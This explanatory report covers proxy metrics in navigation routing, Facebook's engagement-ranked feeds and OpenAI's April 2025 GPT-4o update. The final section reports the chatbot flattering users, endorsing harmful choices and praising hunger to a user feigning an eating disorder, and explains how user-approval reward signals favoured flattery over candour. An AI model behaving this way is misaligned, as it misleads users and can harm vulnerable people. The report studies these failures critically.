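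*A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) cites estimates that 98% of roads are underused and that 16% of highway routes have a quicker alternative. Navigation companies present the spread of traffic from highways to side roads as a gain in efficiency. It can be for drivers, but engineers design local streets in American cities for about 700 vehicles a day, so a street that a routing program treats as underused may already carry as much traffic as it was designed for.

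ABC7 News' *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic* reports that Google told Fremont, California, that its app would not take drivers off a freeway and onto city streets to save less than five minutes. The same article describes the app doing so to save three minutes. Brasuell (2017) reports in *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic* that Los Altos Hills, another California town, asked Waze to remove three roads from its map and learned that the company does not consider such requests.

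### Changing the streets

Towns have had more success by making shortcuts slow or illegal, which changes the travel times and legal routes that the apps use. *Cut-Through Traffic Mitigation Research* (Ackermann, Solomon and Schiesel, 2020) reviewed efforts in nine American communities. Fremont banned turns at rush hour, added stop signs and retimed its traffic lights to delay drivers on Mission Boulevard. Cut-through traffic fell by 70% to 90% in the neighbourhoods with turn bans, and congestion on the boulevard fell by 33%. Drivers who relied on apps did not return to the neighbourhoods once the apps stopped sending them there.

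Fremont also exchanged data with Waze. According to Government Technology's *Fremont Leverages STiR Waze Collaborations to Manage Congestion*, the city used Waze's data to decide where to ban turns. But Ackermann and colleagues report that the partnership alone did little to reduce the traffic, and that the apps changed their routes only after the city changed the traffic rules or lights.

These measures also slow residents down, and some of the traffic moved to other streets. Noe Veloso, a Fremont traffic engineer, said in ABC7 News' *City of Fremont says traffic apps cluttering side streets* that after one left-turn ban the apps sent drivers straight on into another neighbourhood. The city eventually turned to regional causes such as housing. A turn ban in Bellevue, Washington, displaced less traffic. It cut the targeted left turns by 75% to 80%, and traffic fell on most of the neighbourhood's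 streets, probably because there were few other ways in.

### Routing that counts other drivers

The apps could also change how they choose routes. In the invented example, once 1,500 drivers are using the side street, the app could send 80 of them (2% of all drivers) back to the highway. Those 80 would still take 25 minutes, but the other 1,420 would take only 24.2, saving 1,136 minutes in total.

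Google and collaborators including Bayen tried a version of this for six months in ten large American cities, as *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes. The researchers picked about 100 congested road segments in each city. On alternating days, Google Maps steered drivers away from those segments when another route took about as long and used similar types of road. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%.

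This is stronger evidence than the simulations because it compares real traffic with and without the change. The gains are small, partly by design. In an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), Bayen explained that a larger improvement would tempt more people to drive, which would cancel the gain. According to the article, the change saves about 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to the emissions of about 200 vehicles, whereas Google's researchers describe potential savings of thousands of tonnes per city.

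The new routing accounts for delays to other drivers, but still not for effects on residents. In Atlanta it moved traffic from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Its preference for similar types of road should have kept most of those cars off small streets, but Arora and Kreidieh report only speeds and fuel use, not noise or crashes.

To measure the harm to residents, a city would need to know the routes cars take through it. The app companies have this data, but Cabannes knew of no traffic control centre or city engineer in the United States or Europe with access to it. In Fremont, even simple traffic counts were unusable because the detectors on the exit to Mission Boulevard recorded only 14% of the traffic. France has passed a rule requiring navigation apps to share traffic data, although sharing individual journeys would raise privacy concerns. A Connecticut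 legislator has proposed requiring developers to remove small local roads from their algorithms, according to Communications of the ACM.

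## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies use software to predict which posts each user will react to, and use those predictions to decide which posts to show and in what order. The predictions are easy to check, because the company can see whether the user reacted. But a correct prediction doesn't mean that the user was glad to see the post. The ranking also changes what publishers and politicians write, because they learn which kinds of posts rank highly.

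### How the ranking score works

Most large platforms rank posts by *predicted engagement*. For each post that a user might see, a model estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(comment) + w₃·P(share) + …

A feed ranked by predicted engagement scores each post by how likely the user is to engage with it, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) notes that Twitter's algorithm used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes.

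In a hypothetical example, a like has a weight of 1, a share 5 and a comment 30. The model compares a friend's holiday photo with a post attacking a political party's supporters.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.65 |
| Political attack | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.05 + 1.20 + 0.15 = 1.40 |

Suppose all six predictions are exactly right. Of every 1,000 people who see each post, 300 like the photograph and 50 like the attack. The feed still ranks the attack first because it draws 40 comments and the photograph draws 10. All 40 may come from people furious about the attack, but they add as much to the score as congratulations would.

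Engagement is a proxy target for what users value, as cost was for illness in the health-care score. With a weight of 5 for comments instead of 30, both posts would score 0.40. The order therefore depends on the weights, which offline tests of the model's accuracy do not check. Companies check them with *A/B tests*, which give randomly chosen users a new version and compare their behaviour with other users'. But if people argue more under the new version, that can register as a success.

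### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and predicted that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and the company feared that they would eventually leave.

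Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff worked out the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after receiving that feedback. On the resulting scale, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a comment of about five words or more 30.

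Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, which favoured posts from friends. If only strangers reacted to the political attack in the example, its score would fall from 1.40 to 0.42, and the photograph would rank above it. But a post that made friends argue with each other would keep its full score. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research organisation, observed that the surveys did not appear to cover the content of posts or comments.

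Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that, starting in 2017, Facebook's algorithm counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes.

Facebook tested three strengths of the new scale on a subset of users before the launch. In further tests in August 2018, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose. An internal note from November 2019 called the change "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018. The documents seem inconsistent about time spent. In the August tests, people spent less time on Facebook, but according to the 2019 note, they spent more time looking at their News Feeds.

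However, the company's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

### How publishers and parties responded

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while posts about animals and self-care struggled. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

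In November 2018, Facebook's own researchers reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers. A shocking story may attract both clicks and hostile comments, so this does not prove that the comments caused the clicks. The researchers warned that publishers could profit from the pattern while harming their readers. Other internal memos described misinformation and "toxicity" as unusually common among reshared posts.

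In 2019 the company's data scientists found that the same was true of posts that drew many angry reactions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that anger can be justified, for example at a video of police abusing someone. A formula that penalised all angry reactions would rank such posts lower too.

Political parties provide the clearest evidence that people adapted. Facebook staff who visited Europe reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and that its social media team explicitly attributed the change to the new algorithm. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

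These are the parties' own estimates, and blaming Facebook may have been convenient for them. But they were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and the company heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Outside figures are harder to interpret. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, but the clashes could explain much of that. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a 2019 report on American pages found that the change had favoured articles on subjects such as abortion and guns.

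### Facebook's repairs and its reply

One part of Facebook's algorithm favoured posts that were likely to attract comments or further shares as they were reshared from person to person. Early tests showed that weakening this effect for posts on civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But Stepanov's notes of the meeting say the company would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore willing to reject a fix to protect MSI (meaningful social interactions), a measure it had introduced to improve people's well-being.

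Facebook also lowered the value of an "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. A blog post about the Washington Post's reporting, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, says that setting it to zero had no effect on engagement. If so, the company had gained little from rewarding anger.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It later showed people less news and politics altogether. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examines this using more than five million posts from 40 news organisations. Showing less news limits the reach of sober reporting as well as hostile political posts. Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz reports whether political parties became more positive after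 any of these changes.

The company disputed much of this account. A spokeswoman said that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a team worked to limit this. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations".

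Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the internal researchers had claimed only that the change had unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

### What users click and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users to test whether hostile posts do well simply because people want them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

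The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's tweets and the latest ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. As a rough guide, researchers often call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
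| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so an A/B test that measured time would have favoured it, even though it chose political tweets that people said they did not want.

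The researchers also tried ranking the same tweets by what each person had asked to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this problem. Because the test used only about 20 tweets per person, it could not show what a platform might achieve with all the tweets available to it.

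Some companies survey users about individual posts, train a model to predict the answers and include the predictions in the ranking. A group of experts from seven platforms agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, though, so the rankings still depend mainly on engagement. Training on users' feedback can also go wrong. For example, a chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up ratings can learn to flatter them.

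### Experiments on people's feeds

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to single tweets. Other researchers have changed people's feeds for longer and then measured their political attitudes. The largest such study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), took place with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023), and the researchers gave some of them a chronological feed for three months.

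People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the algorithm. Scimex, a science news service, reports that they spent 37% more time each day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for those who kept the algorithm. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their attitudes did not change measurably, including their *affective polarization*, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations.

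A companion experiment cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted hostile posts directly and did not need the platform's permission. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and counted the post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days of observation, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down in some users' feeds and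 adding more of them to others'.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) reports feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of the recent growth in American polarization. The estimates are imprecise. The first has a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

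Removing hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, likes or shares. Hostile political posts did not draw more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts as a group drew more than other posts. This suggests that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined the algorithm as the company ran it. Researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter already used the chronological feed, so the study could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

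Switching on X's algorithmic feed increased people's use of the platform and moved some of their opinions to the right. Users whose feed was switched on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party allegiance.

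Differences between the feeds help explain the shift. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see posts from them.

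That explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The shift to the right is also specific to X in 2023 and might not occur under a different algorithm or owner.

### Why the results differ

A chronological feed on Facebook removed some uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, and these effects could have offset each other. Piccardi's extension, by contrast, removed about 91% of hostile posts and left the rest of the feed unchanged.

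The studies also measured different outcomes at different times. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, when a reaction is strongest. In Piccardi's experiment, hostile posts raised anger by about five points out of 100 when the survey appeared inside the feed, but a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Feelings about a political party form over many years, so a feed may shift opinions about this month's news without changing how people feel about a party, which would fit the results from X.

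Timing may also have affected the results of the 2020 experiments. Facebook had already reduced partisan content before they began, so a chronological feed had less to undo. And if an algorithm mainly influences whom people choose to follow, switching it off for three months won't reveal that influence, because people have already made those choices.

### What experiments on single users miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently, because nearly all of their audience still had the old ranking.

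In an invented example, a political party publishes ten posts a week, five of them negative. A platform introduces a ranking that rewards anger, and the party responds by making eight of its ten posts negative. The algorithm shows each follower five posts, all negative. Researchers then give a few followers a chronological feed that shows all ten posts.

| | Share of negative posts in the feed |
|---|---|
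| Engagement ranking, after the party adapts | 100% |
| Chronological feed for a few followers, after the party adapts | 80% |
| Chronological feed for everyone, if the party had never adapted | 50% |

The researchers compare the first two rows and find a difference of 20 percentage points, but the full effect of the ranking is 50 points. They miss the other 30 because the party's new posts reach both groups, so the effect of those posts cancels out in the comparison. A larger sample would make the 20-point estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

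Facebook's tests before the 2018 launch had the same limitation. Political parties could not adapt to the new ranking while only some users had it, so the tests could measure an increase in comments but not how politicians would change their posts to get them. Once everyone had the new ranking, a feedback loop was possible in which parties wrote angrier posts, people reacted to them, and the model learned from those reactions.

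Detecting this would require changing the feed for a whole country or another fairly separate community and comparing it with others. By September 2018 Facebook was using a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries, but it had picked them because the original version was not working well for the business there, not at random. Differences in their politics would therefore be hard to interpret.

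In experiments, engagement ranking on Twitter showed people angrier political posts and made them angrier as they read, and seeing more or fewer hostile posts for a week slightly changed how people felt about the other party. Harm to society as a whole is plausible but much less certain than these effects on individuals. The parties' accounts show how it could happen, but nobody has measured how much angrier the ranking made politics. Hostility between American parties has been rising since the late 1970s, long before social media, and has not risen consistently in many other countries.

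### Well-being

A feed may make people angry about politics without making them unhappy. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on users' life satisfaction.

Leaving a platform altogether seems to have more effect than changing how it ranks posts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Their well-being rose, but they knew less about politics. An American experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 also found a small improvement in well-being, of about 0.09 standard deviations. Deactivation removes friends' posts, advertisements and scrolling time as well as the ranking, so these studies cannot show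 whether a different ranking would help.

Researchers disagree most about teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among young people. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that the correlations are generally small and that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more. The experiments described here cannot settle the argument, because their participants were adults.

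### The 2026 trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who said the two verdicts had ended the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children".

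A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In June the judge refused to set aside the verdict, which was worth $6 million according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

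The verdict shows that a jury can hold a platform responsible for its design, which matters because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But a civil jury decides only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and this one was judging the injury to one person. Its decision does not show how many other children the platforms have harmed, or how much of the harm came from ranking posts by engagement rather than from other features.

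## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Social media feeds use people's reactions to choose which posts to show, and a chatbot's developer can also use reactions to train the model that writes the replies. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update did well in the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call *sycophancy*.

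### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon posted many examples of the chatbot's eager praise on social media. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) discusses one in which ChatGPT approved of a user's decision to put a favourite kitchen appliance ahead of the safety of five animals.

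Another example was more worrying. Somebody pretending to have an eating disorder described welcoming hunger and dizziness and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT responded with slogans in praise of hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that recent updates had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested in The Decoder (2025) that instructions alone could not remove the behaviour because training had built it into the model's parameters. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

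OpenAI published a fuller account that Friday, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In it, the company acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models in stages. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text by training on a large amount of writing, then train it on examples of ideal answers. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes responses to a prompt and the training program scores them using several *reward signals*. The program then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

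Each signal measures something different, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe or follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The developers set the weight of each signal, much as Facebook decided how many points a comment was worth.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can rate an answer before acting on it, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The ratings are therefore a proxy for helpfulness. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

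In an invented example, a user asks ChatGPT about a business plan with a serious flaw. ChatGPT could candidly point out the flaw or flatter the user by calling the plan brilliant. The main reward signal scores answers for quality and honesty, and an approval signal predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up. Two teams each propose a change that moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to the approval signal.

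| | Main signal | Approval signal | Score before | Score with one change | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Each team tests its own change and finds that the candid answer still wins. Together, the changes give approval 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins whenever that weight exceeds a third. Both signals still work as intended. The main signal gives a higher score to the candid answer, and the approval signal correctly predicts that users will like the flattering one.

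OpenAI's update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and *memory* (the details ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no weights or measurements that outsiders could use to check it. The role of memory is especially uncertain, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

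### The checks before launch

OpenAI tested the new model offline on sets of questions that covered mathematics, coding, general conversation and other subjects. The results generally looked good, including those for the model's behaviour. The company later concluded that these tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, such as people seeking dangerous information, but also covered the model's answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI does not give the update's results, but it runs these tests before letting any users try a model, so the update presumably passed. The company also measured false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a poor result would not normally have stopped a launch.

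In the A/B test that followed, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use ChatGPT. The ratings were therefore used in both training and testing, as costs were for the health-care score. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test whether or not its advice had improved. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the version known internally as "HH" won these tests because users came back more often.

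Only OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, noticed a problem. Accounts differ on how clearly they described it. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. If that is right, OpenAI overruled people who had correctly identified the problem.

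OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. The testers had only their own judgement to weigh against good results from the offline evaluations and the A/B test. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said that "this was the wrong call".

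### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two statements OpenAI said it would:

- block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version before launch
- give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses their feedback
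- let users choose from several default personalities
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

There is evidence of progress on some of these. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). These tests cover the more dangerous forms of excessive agreement, such as affirming a delusion, but not everyday flattery. By January 2026, users could also choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026).

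Of OpenAI's promises, the one to block launches is the most relevant to what went wrong in April and the hardest for outsiders to check. New tests do not show whether the company will hold back a model that users like the next time its testers object. Outsiders could see that only if OpenAI disclosed a launch it had blocked for this reason.

### Sycophancy beyond the update

The rollback did not rid ChatGPT of sycophancy. The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from March 2025, had problems with it too. That same month, weeks before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble.

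Other companies have the same problem. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, told Fortune (2025) that fully solving it would probably require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how widespread the behaviour was in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and several whose parameters anyone can download. The study examined whether models approved of what users had done or planned to do, whereas earlier studies had mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. The researchers used another language model to classify the answers, then calculated the share that affirmed the user's action among those that took a clear position.

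| Type of prompt | Number | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit posts by someone whom other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | not given | 47% |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but it is not entirely clear whether the paper's figures are relative increases or differences in percentage points. For advice, the figure is 48% and people affirmed 39% of users' actions, so the models affirmed about 58% if the increase is relative and about 87% if it is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

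The Reddit result also needs careful interpretation. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose authors the community had condemned. A model that answered at random would side with about half of these authors, close to the 51% in the study. Adding posts whose authors the community had supported would distinguish sycophancy from random answering, since a sycophantic model would side with nearly all of those authors and a random one with about half. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users may have their own norms and biases, but they found similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

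### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, without knowing that online opinion had gone against their side. They read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions.

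The table shows how much the participants who received support differed from those who received criticism, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

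Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

People still preferred the supportive replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. When they knew an AI had written the reply, they trusted the AI more and were 13% more willing to use it again. This helps explain why the April update did well with OpenAI's test users. A company that trains its models on ratings and chooses between them by how often people return will tend to reward sycophancy at both steps.

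A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI rather than a person. Making a chatbot sound less friendly or labelling its answers more clearly is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiments have limits, some of which the researchers point out. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and flattery alone may have a smaller effect. The studies also recorded people's intentions right after they read a reply or finished a single conversation, but not whether they later apologised. In the experiment on real conflicts, some participants may have been in the right, and nobody heard the other side. All participants were in the United States,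 and norms about apology and blame vary between cultures.

These results also come from an older generation of models. ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o, so the study's 49% does not measure today's chatbots. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, gives some indication of change, but only for conversations with people in distress.

### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of serious trouble in their conversations with ChatGPT. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to the 500 million weekly users the company had reported in April.

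| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

These figures do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Some people in any large population are in crisis, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. The estimates are also uncertain, because these conversations are so rare that many of the flagged ones may be false alarms. The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

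The figures do show how much a small change in the model's behaviour could matter. If a new version responded badly to another 1% of the people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 7,500 people in a week.

OpenAI reports that more than 170 clinicians helped it improve the model's responses. Some of them compared answers from an updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on mental health emergencies, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

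OpenAI's automated tests showed much larger gains over the version of GPT-5 from two months earlier. On mental health, for example, the share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI had used the same detailed guides to train the model and to define a good answer, so a high score mainly shows that the model had learned the guides. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, although pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers. The clinicians also did not follow what happened to the people who received the answers.

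### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, negligence and a defective product. They allege that OpenAI blocked conversations when users asked for copyrighted material but chose not to when users talked about self-harm. The company published plans for better safeguards the same day.

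The court has since grouped the case with similar ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48, among the claims. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers by August 2026.

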